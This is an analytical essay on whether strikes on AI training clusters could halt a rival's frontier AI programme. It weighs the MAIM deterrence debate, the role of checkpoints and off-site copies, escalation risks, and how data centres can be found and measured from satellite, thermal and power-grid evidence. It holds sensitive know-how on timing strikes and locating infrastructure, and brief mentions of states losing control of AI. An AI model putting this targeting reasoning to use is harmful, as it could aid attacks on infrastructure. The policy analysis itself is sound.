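# Whether strikes on training clusters can halt a frontier AI programme

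## What a training run is and what a strike could destroy

Compute denial means stopping or slowing a rival's AI development by taking away the computing capacity it needs. Export controls on AI chips are a mild form, and a physical attack on the data centres that hold the chips is the severe form. The target of such an attack is a frontier programme, an organisation's or state's continuing effort to build the most capable AI models. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in TIME magazine an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) then set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage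 them. MIRI's later essay *Refining MAIM* opens with Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes.

Whether such a strike would work depends on how developers make a model, and on where the results sit while they are making it.

### One run from start to finish

The models behind today's chatbots each consist of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them to an input. Whoever has the weights can run the model. A training run is the continuous computation that turns random weights into useful ones, and it lasts weeks or months.

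Training proceeds in steps, and *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides each step into three operations. The forward pass runs a batch of data through the model with its current weights. The backward pass calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error. The update then adjusts the weights, along with a second set of numbers belonging to the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how far each weight should move. Each step starts from the weights and optimizer numbers that the previous one produced, so a developer who loses the result of step 40,000 can recompute it only by repeating the earlier steps or loading a saved copy of their result. The chips also have to exchange results at each step, so developers use a training cluster, a set of AI chips wired together closely enough to work on one run.

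The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, has published an unusually full record of one such run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model with 32 billion weights, which took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Most of that time was spent on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. It processed 5.5 trillion fragments, first for 9.5 days on half the cluster and then for 35 days on all of it. The team then trained the model on richer material (mathematics, code, worked answers) in two parallel runs and merged the results. Teaching it to handle long documents took about another day.

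Post-training took the last nine days. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This stage lasted about five days, and the team lost at least one of them to instability. After the release, Ai2 resumed its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and got a better model. The developer largely decides when a run ends, and can resume it later if it has a saved copy.

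Reinforcement learning spreads copies of the weights more widely than pretraining does. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, distinguishes trainers, which hold and update the main copy of the weights, from generators, which produce attempts, and verifiers, which score them. The trainers repeatedly send new weights to the generators. In the set-up described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), 8 chips train and 16 generate, and the generators receive new weights after every training step. Generators in another city would therefore hold a nearly current copy of the weights. Generation can also use most of the energy in this stage. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report that it accounted for 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. They also call the generators' work functionally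 identical to serving, which means running a finished model for users.

Olmo 3 illustrates the order of events in a training run, but the leading companies' runs are much larger. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, pretrained a model of 225.8 billion weights on 6,144 chips, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The leading companies work on a still larger scale and publish far less. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has also grown, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake any longer run.

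### What a checkpoint holds and where it sits

Large clusters break down often. Zhang and colleagues cite a training run for the model OPT-175B that needed more than 105 restarts in 33 days. Developers therefore save checkpoints and, after a failure, resume from the last valid one.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at one moment, and the training state is much larger than the model. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance, gives the usual breakdown. The working copy of the weights takes 2 bytes per weight, and a more precise master copy and the optimizer's two running averages together take another 12. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 2 terabytes of saved data to run, and about 14 to resume training exactly where it stopped. The proportions vary between systems. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, reports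 923 gigabytes for the full checkpoint and about 225 for the weights alone.

A developer who had saved only the weights would probably be worse off than one with a full checkpoint, but far better off than one starting again. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimizer's numbers essential for a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of large spikes or noisy updates without them. Both papers are describing a restart in the middle of a stage. Developers seem to need less when they move from one stage to the next. Ai2 merged two models before going on, and Poolside averaged its ten latest checkpoints and used the average as its finished base model. An average has no optimizer history of its own, which suggests that the next stage began from weights alone.

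A training run can resume from a checkpoint on different machines from the ones that saved it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint format that lets a run resume on a different arrangement of chips, and the Olmo 3 run doubled its number of chips partway through pretraining. The new cluster has to be big enough, and someone has to adapt the software to it.

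Saved checkpoints are no help if they are destroyed along with the building. In *FlashNext-RL*, the team saves the full checkpoint to a drive inside the training machine because that is quick, and accepts that the checkpoint will be lost if the machine needs replacing. Such a copy protects against a software crash but not against a strike that destroys the machine. An off-site copy is a checkpoint or set of weights stored far enough away to survive the loss of the site where it was made, and a developer can save checkpoints frequently without having one.

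### The final run and the experiments before it

The run that produces a named model is the last and largest of many. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments at various scales, on generating training data and on models that were never released. The final run's share of computation is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy. Morrison and colleagues similarly found that development, including failed runs, took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours they counted at Ai2, or 82.2%.

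An attacker who destroys a final run therefore eliminates the smaller part of what the programme has paid for. The lessons from earlier experiments are held in code, settings and the memories of staff who know what failed, and they take up very little space. Ai2 worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to its large model. After learning from its big model, Poolside took a smaller one from the start of training to release in five weeks. A developer who loses a run has to repeat it, but can skip most of the experiments that led to it.

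If a programme uses most of its computing for experiments, losing the cluster means losing the next year's experiments as well as the current run, and the experiments may be the greater loss. The size of that loss depends on whether the experiments need the big cluster. Many published experiments used small stand-in models, which fit on a small fraction of it.

### Work done and capacity to continue

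A strike on a training site could thus destroy the work already done, the capacity to continue, or both. The work already done is the training state as it stands on that day, and it is lost only if no off-site copy exists. The capacity to continue consists of the chips, the wiring between them, and the power and cooling they need. A programme can lose this capacity at any time, during a run or between runs, and copying can't protect it. The MIRI essay addresses both kinds of loss, arguing that developers can go back to the last good version after sabotage and that an attack on hardware has trouble reaching enough of it.

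An attacker that wants to destroy the work must know that a run has begun, and roughly when, because it must strike before the first copy leaves the site. To destroy the capacity, it may only need to know where the capacity is, since a large building with its own power supply stays in place whether or not anyone is training in it. But it must know about all the capacity that matters, including chips that are serving users today and could be used for training next month. That can mean many sites, and Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an escalation ladder that places an attack on many data centres among the broader hostilities, one rung above an attack on data centres as such.

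The replication window is the time from the start of a run until its first useful off-site copy exists. A copy is useful if the developer could resume from it elsewhere and would rather do that than start again. The window's length depends on how often the run saves its state, how fast the copies travel, and the developer's security policy. If the developer keeps the weights in one building to prevent theft, the window stays open.

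By this definition, a strike inside the window can destroy no more training than the window's length. If the first useful copy leaves on the third day, even a perfectly timed strike destroys less than three days of training. After that, a strike destroys the work done since the latest off-site copy. Targeting the work itself is therefore worthwhile only if copies leave late, rarely or never.

### Lost run, delay, halt

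People who disagree about whether a strike would "work" often have different results in mind. The result could be a lost run, meaning the run's work is gone; a delay, meaning the strike sets the programme back by a stated time; or a halt, meaning the programme stops for as long as the attacker needs. That might be a few months for a state that wants to catch up, or many years for one that wants the technology never to be developed.

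A little arithmetic connects them. Suppose a run needs $T$ days in all and the strike comes on day $t$. The latest off-site copy holds the work up to day $s$, with $s = 0$ if there is no copy. The developer needs $R$ days to get another cluster going, and this cluster works at a fraction $f$ of the old speed. The run would have ended on day $T$ and now ends on day $t + R + (T-s)/f$, so the delay is

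$$D = t + R + \frac{T-s}{f} - T.$$

If the new cluster is as fast as the old one, this simplifies to $D = R + (t - s)$, the time to restore capacity plus the work lost.

Suppose an attacker who needs to stop the programme for a year destroys the whole cluster on day 60 of a 100-day run. No copy of the partly trained model has left the site, so the developer has to start again. It has a second cluster of equal speed that was serving customers, and can clear it in ten days. By the first standard the strike succeeds completely, because the run is lost. But it delays the programme by only 70 days, or 170 if the second cluster is half as fast, which is months short of a year.

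Suppose the same strike hits a developer that sent a copy off-site on day 58 but owns no second cluster, cannot rent one, and needs 400 days to build one. The strike fails the first standard because the run survives, with only two days' work lost. But building a cluster and redoing that work takes 402 days, which is longer than the year's delay the attacker wanted.

The formula covers only one training run, but a programme includes other work. A developer waiting for chips can continue small experiments, drop the interrupted run in favour of a better one, or improve a finished model. Strikes on a training cluster would not destroy finished models if their weights are held at other sites for serving. A halt in this sense would keep a rival from building its next model, but the rival could still use its last one.

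In the short version of the formula, the lost work, $t - s$, can never exceed the time the run has been going, which is about nine months at most if Epoch AI is right about the economics. The time to restore capacity, $R$, has no such limit. An attacker who needs a delay of several years has to get nearly all of it from $R$, or from leaving the rival with so few chips that $f$ is tiny.

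## The strategic argument for and against

How much delay an attacker needs depends on what it fears. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a single state controlling superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that rivals would have strong reasons to prevent this and fairly easy ways to do it. They present MAIM both as a forecast of how great powers will behave and as a policy for them to adopt.

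### Why a rival would act

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the paper's critics six months after it appeared, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. They would also have to worry that the state might lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too.

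*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the danger could arrive quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously and build their own successors. The first state to reach this point might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the gap would grow so wide. In 2025 they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, and thought it could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that little can be inferred from today's small gaps about what happens after a recursion begins. They may be right, but their argument requires a recursion of a particular speed. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a very fast recursion could be over before a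 rival noticed, and a slow one might never produce a decisive lead. He thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably leave time to respond.

The rival's government also has to believe all this. Wildeford and Delaney think it might not, or not confidently enough to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and military hackers prepare attacks on it, even when little is at stake. This is good evidence that governments would prepare to act, but weaker evidence that a head of government would bomb a data centre because of a forecast. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the MAIM proposal as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence, and an adviser who shared her view would be a serious obstacle to a strike.

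### From espionage to strikes

The ladder of responses starts with espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building. It then rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities. A state that begins low can show that it is serious while the rival still has time to back down, and can find out whether milder measures are enough. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed published in TIME the same week as the paper, describes a hypothetical US threat of cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Physical strikes are therefore only one of the proposed measures, and are expected to come after milder ones.

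Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons for thinking that sabotage would work. Frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security. They say the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses only by diverting time and effort from staying ahead.

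The size of the buildings makes computing capacity easier to hit, and the fragile supply chain makes it slower to replace, but neither stops a copy of the weights from leaving the site. The recursion that MAIM is mainly meant to interrupt would also begin only after a model capable of research exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes this recursion as thousands of AIs doing research at once, which means thousands of copies of a model running on a great many chips. By then the developer would quite possibly hold the weights in more than one place. In its central case, MAIM is therefore an argument for attacking capacity. Destroying a half-finished training run matters mainly to an attacker who wants to act before the capable model exists.

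### Conditions that evidence can test

To destroy a run's work, the attacker has to finish before the first useful off-site copy exists. If $W$ is the replication window and all times run from the start of training, the condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{strike}} < W.$$

Suppose a state needs 20 days to be confident that a training run has begun, 10 to decide whether to attack and 2 to carry out the attack. It can destroy the whole run only if no useful copy of the model leaves the cluster during those 32 days. The state could shorten the decision period by settling in advance what it would attack and on what evidence, though governments have often taken a long time over such decisions. Deciding in advance also leaves less time to discover that the evidence is wrong.

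Halting the programme is a matter of how much capacity the attacker destroys and how long the rival takes to replace it. Suppose a strike removes a share $x$ of the programme's computing, and replacing it takes $B$ months. If progress is proportional to computing and the surviving chips keep working, the programme loses $xB$ months of full-speed work. An attacker who needs a delay of $H$ months therefore needs

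$$xB \geq H.$$

Destroying half of a developer's capacity delays it by only six months if replacement takes a year. For the destruction of 80% to cause a two-year delay, replacement would have to take 30 months. These estimates rest on the rough assumption that progress slows in proportion to the capacity lost. The developer could lose less time than estimated by moving its surviving chips to the most important work, or more if those chips are too scattered for a large run.

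The value of $H$ varies greatly between attackers. A state six months behind might be content with a delay of about six months if its own programme kept going, but the victim would have an obvious incentive to disrupt that programme. A state with no serious programme has no prospect of catching up, so a temporary delay only postpones its problem. Hendrycks and Khoja use Russia as an example of a country that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models.

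The last condition is that the attacker has to prefer the likely response to the future it is trying to prevent, whether the strike would make the target lose a training run or halt its programme. That includes the response it would face if the strike failed or the target turned out to be harmless.

### A threat can work without a decisive strike

These conditions concern denial, meaning a strike's ability to take away the rival's work or capacity. Deterrence works by influencing the rival's decision, and if it succeeds, no attack is needed.

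Suppose a state is considering a bid for superintelligence. Let $q$ be its estimate of the chance that rivals will stop it, and $G$ what it would gain, compared with holding back, if they didn't. Let $C$ be what it would lose by being stopped, again compared with holding back. It should hold back when $qC > (1-q)G$, or

$$q > \frac{G}{G+C}.$$

If the gain is as large as the loss, the state breaks even at a 50% chance of being stopped. If the gain is nine times the loss, the state should go ahead unless that chance is above 90%.

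Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, in effect objected that $C$ is close to zero. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. If $C$ is zero, only certain failure would deter it. In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis puts more weight on $G$. He argues that a threat only to delay leaders is unlikely to be enough if they believe that the prize is permanent security and the alternative is subjugation. He allows that many leaders dislike risk and might hold back from a gamble that this calculation favours.

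Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend resources on protecting its project. It might also choose safer methods if its rivals tied their threats to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know what kind of state they faced and could justify stronger measures.

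The point about safer methods is the best of these because it changes what the rival has to give up. A state that can keep most of its AI programme, and need only avoid fully automated research, gains less by defying the threat than one told to shut everything down. The point about justifying stronger measures is a weaker answer to Abecassis, who predicted that MAIM would have to move from denial towards punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Punishment raises $C$, but also the risk of a wider war.

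A strike that would set a programme back by only a few months might still deter a rival that stood to lose much more than those months. A state might also be able to wreck its rival's computing capacity but fail to deter it, because the rival doesn't believe the state would attack.

### Where to draw the line

A state that threatens to act has to say, at least roughly, what would trigger its response. Abecassis thinks a recursion is a poor trigger because it comes very late and might move too fast for a rival to identify and respond to. AI research is also being automated gradually, so a developer could approach recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. A foreign government can't infer much from the start of a training run either, since developers themselves can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The model's abilities can also grow after training, as people find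 better ways to use it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. States could begin with a similar ambiguity about AI and clarify it by talking to one another.

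This reply is convincing about deterrence but much less so about denial. A developer unsure where the line is may well keep its distance. But before a government can enforce the line, its leaders have to agree that the rival has crossed it, and a vague rule gives them more to argue about. This lengthens $t_{\text{decide}}$ in the first condition.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in large data centres. An outsider could monitor these more easily, and stopping them would prevent the dangerous models from being built. He acknowledges that it would also delay many of AI's benefits. An attacker enforcing this earlier line would target capacity, so the replication window would no longer matter.

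Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines and expect inspections to help enforce them. Abecassis thinks this part of MAIM is circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but needs the inspections to know when sabotage would be justified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise challenges the assumption that states can reliably observe one another's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states won't hurry to accept verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence supplies one. This explains why a worried state might eventually agree to inspections, but not how the threatening state would choose its targets in the meantime, except by relying on its spies.

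### Delay, repair and repetition

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow AI work, not stop it. Hardware varies in make and is spread across many sites and operators. He thinks defenders would notice an attack and stop it before it reached most of the chips, and that conventional weapons would have much the same difficulty reaching them. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild destroyed data centres or move training to other facilities. A sufficiently motivated state might also spread training over many places or put its data centres underground.

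Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development is vulnerable now, and that protecting it would be slow and would make the developer somewhat less competitive. They also claim less for MAIM than critics sometimes assume. They hope it would hold off destabilising projects for some years, a delay they see as worthwhile if states use it to negotiate a more stable arrangement.

A delay of several years might require repeated strikes, and later strikes would probably add less delay than the first. After the first attack, the victim would have every reason to disperse its chips, protect them and keep spare capacity, so a second attack would destroy a smaller share. The victim would also have had time to plan its reply. A state that means to repeat its strikes is therefore planning a long campaign against another great power, and has to judge the risks of the whole campaign before it begins.

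### Accepting the reply

Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of retaliation is the biggest problem with the threat. According to them, the 2018 US nuclear posture review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they expect a missile strike on an American data centre to be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer living with American dominance to risking nuclear war, and the United States could encourage that preference by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres.

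Hendrycks and Khoja say that such objections judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction depends on a state's ability to hit back after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on acting first, so a state need not preserve a retaliatory force or prove who attacked it. MAIM's proponents haven't always made this distinction clear. The TIME op-ed warned that dangerous projects "will provoke retaliation". But even the clearer version doesn't answer Wildeford and Delaney's main worry, which is that the victim will retaliate for the sabotage and that the attacker, foreseeing this, will hold back.

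Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that a state facing total defeat will accept enormous risks. The credibility of a threatened strike therefore depends on the argument about motive. A Chinese threat to attack is believable if China's leaders are sure that an American superintelligence would mean the end of their government, but not if they think they could copy the technology within a year.

A threat can be believable without such certainty. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* applies the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's idea of the "threat that leaves something to chance" to the AI race. A state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that make an accidental one more likely. Each rung of the sabotage ladder could work like this. The attacker only has to be willing to run a risk, and the rival then has to decide whether to run it too. This makes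 small attacks more coercive than their damage alone would make them, but only because the conflict really might escalate out of control.

A state might also strike too early because it had misjudged its rival's progress, as Rehman and his colleagues warned. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that the danger comes from any race to superintelligence, and that better communication and inspections, both part of their proposal, would reduce it. That is a fair defence of MAIM with inspections. Without them, states would still be threatening projects they understood poorly, and each would know that waiting for better evidence might mean acting too late.

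The two sides also disagree about whether developers should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that others would see as a drastic escalation, because a frightened rival may go to war to stop a project it can't sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's alternative, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. An attacker has less to gain from striking a resilient programme. Whether resilience also makes the attacker more desperate depends on how frightened the attacker already is, and neither side can settle that with a general argument.

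Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would work, with China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China takes actions that delay American AI development by at least six months and, if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The product is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But his second step already includes that delay, so his figures imply a 42% chance of a delay of that length through sabotage and a 25% chance of the delay followed by an American retreat. Neither figure includes cases where the threat alone is enough. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how someone can take MAIM seriously and still expect it to fail more often than not.

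### Formal models and war games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI at least as good as people across a wide range of work. The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

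Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 4, and the rival gets 0. Sabotage then gives a higher payoff whatever the other country does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both choose it and end up with 1. Now suppose that sabotaging a peaceful rival achieves little or provokes damaging retaliation, so the saboteur gets only 2. Mutual restraint is then also stable, because neither country gains by being the first to break it. Such a model shows what follows if sabotage is worthwhile, but whether it is worthwhile depends on engineering and the victim's likely response, which have to be assessed separately.

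Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising because, as Kluth notes, rational players who face the same dilemma repeatedly can reach stability by punishing each other's betrayals in the next round. The difference may arise because an AI breakthrough might leave the loser with no next round. Root does find that conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended. Another RAND model covers the choice of whether to accelerate AGI development, with the benefits of being first set against similar dangers, including war between great powers.

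War games use human players instead of fixed payoffs. Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which play national governments and technology companies in a race to advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, teams playing governments sometimes use military action when they think they are falling behind, to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers have become more concerned about this over time. The finding supports the claim about motive, but it is weaker evidence about real leaders, who would have to live with the consequences.

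Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both carry on more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the outcomes partly reflect the assumptions of whoever runs the game, who has to decide how much damage an attack does. Still, both sides in these games usually put up with sabotage and stay in the race, which is not what Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

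RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress. It also looks at how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks that players will take. RAND describes the results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

RAND ran an earlier set of games from the victim's side for *Infinite Potential*. Between June 2025 and April 2026, players including former federal officials took part in seven two-hour games. They acted as American policymakers while China exploited public anger about AI through a covert influence campaign and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify who was responsible and agree on a response in time for it to be useful.

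Uncertainty about who carried out an attack might help the attacker, since a confused victim is slow to hit back, but it is a problem for the idea of an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who is behind it. But they also want the early attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. If the rival's officials can't distinguish a foreign warning from a domestic protest, they won't know that there is anyone to negotiate with, and the attacker will have to choose between giving up and doing something more obvious.

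## Studies of what can be seen from outside

An attacker that wants to destroy computing capacity mainly needs to know where the large sites are and how much computing each one holds, but one that wants to time a strike on a training run must also know that the run has begun. This gives four questions, in rising order of difficulty: whether a large site exists, whether it is powered and working, whether its chips are training models or serving users, and whether a particular run has begun. Published studies can locate large data centres and estimate their size fairly well, but they reveal much less about what the chips inside are doing unless the owner cooperates.

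### Finding the sites

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how its researchers find them. The search usually begins with text, such as a company announcement, news story or social media post. In one case the researchers read that Amazon was building in an American county. They looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew.

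Large AI data centres are easy to recognise once someone looks in the right place, because they need so much cooling equipment outside the building. They are also hard to build in secret. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that construction at the largest scale can occupy thousands of workers from several organisations and takes around two years. It calls the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" for this reason.

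Satellite photographs are best at confirming and measuring a site that someone has already heard about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained imagery analyst, doubts that ordinary satellite photographs can find even very large data centres from scratch, since the buildings may look too generic. Smaller ones can occupy existing offices or factories and show nothing distinctive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that photographs are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. In the United States, permits and local newspapers often reveal new sites. In a more closed country, a foreign intelligence service may have to find them some other way.

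According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Epoch's database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, at 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, attributes to the limits of open sources. Strider and SCSP (2025), an intelligence company and a Washington policy group, cite a Chinese government-affiliated research institute's count of more than 250 Chinese AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Epoch gives priority to big sites and some of the 250 may be small or exist only as announcements. Still, Epoch's list is a very incomplete record of China's AI data centres.

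Epoch estimates its coverage by comparing the computing it has located with the total implied by chip sales. Trade records can narrow this comparison down to a country, so an observer can know that the country has many more chips than its known sites would hold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and domestic production data to estimate where in the world AI chips have gone, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments use customs data to follow the key components of large computing facilities. Neither method shows where in a country the chips are. For China, even the total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts a count and expresses the hope that the American government secretly maintains a credible one.

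Governments have instruments that private researchers lack. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the chips give off a lot of heat. Governments also have ways of detecting underground construction. A government could still try to hide computing capacity by scattering it or mixing it with ordinary industry, though this would be less convenient.

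The same paper cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which routinely uses satellite images to check what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. This precedent is more encouraging for arms control than for an attacker, because the IAEA can send people to look at a suspicious building and a state planning a strike usually can't.

### Size and activity

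Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much computing it can support. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units on a satellite image and estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. If there are $n$ units with a capacity of $c$ each, the power available to the computers is

$$P = \frac{nc}{h},$$

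where $h$ is an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one Google building the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document.

Results are usually rougher than that. Where the researchers had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it. They had tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites could well be larger. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of a site's computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. For an estimate of 500 megawatts, that gives a range of about 360 to 700, with a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The researchers have also made bigger mistakes,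 once taking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculating an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The model does not cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious external cooling.

Errors of this size matter little to an attacker choosing which known sites are important, but the sites it hasn't located matter much more. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's known sites hold the same share of its computing as Epoch's database holds of the world's, that a strike destroys all of them, and that replacement takes 12 months. By the rough formula $xB$, the programme loses about 5.5 months of work. Across Epoch's confidence interval, the loss ranges from 3.6 to 9.5 months, so the attacker could destroy every site it knew about and still not know where in that range the delay would fall.

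Rooftop equipment doesn't prove that a data centre's computers are running, or even that the building is finished. The Federation of American Scientists compared one developer's announcements about a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with dated images. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and what appeared to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures". Photographs are good for checking claims about construction progress because building work visibly changes the ground. After a site opens, they may show little activity beyond parked cars.

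Heat is a more direct sign of activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, since its chips run constantly, and rates thermal imaging as feasible within a year. The Federation's report lists thermal imaging as a subject for further research, and mentions a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Epoch sometimes uses thermal video from drones to establish when a site begins operating, but this is hardly practical over a hostile country. Observers also have to estimate what happens between images. Globaia assumes steady growth between verified readings. A government with its own satellites would have shorter gaps between images, but would still have to estimate what happened during them.

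### Training or serving

A foreign government that has found a site, estimated its size and confirmed that it is giving off heat still has to work out what the chips are doing. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre by its hardware, and the sites in its database may be used for experiments, training or serving users. Epoch AI's researchers often don't know which company is using a site, because rental agreements are secret.

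A data centre's size can mislead foreign analysts, who might reasonably take a very large cluster for a training project. According to TechNode (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators at a single data centre, which would make it one of the largest known clusters of Huawei's AI chips. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips for serving models and has no current plans to train on them. This information came from people familiar with the plans, which DeepSeek could change without altering the building.

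Electricity use is the physical sign most likely to distinguish training a model from serving it to users. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, then calculate again, so their demand for power rises and falls together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large jobs on Nvidia H100 machines in which these swings repeated at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller swings from serving, because smaller groups of servers work in step.

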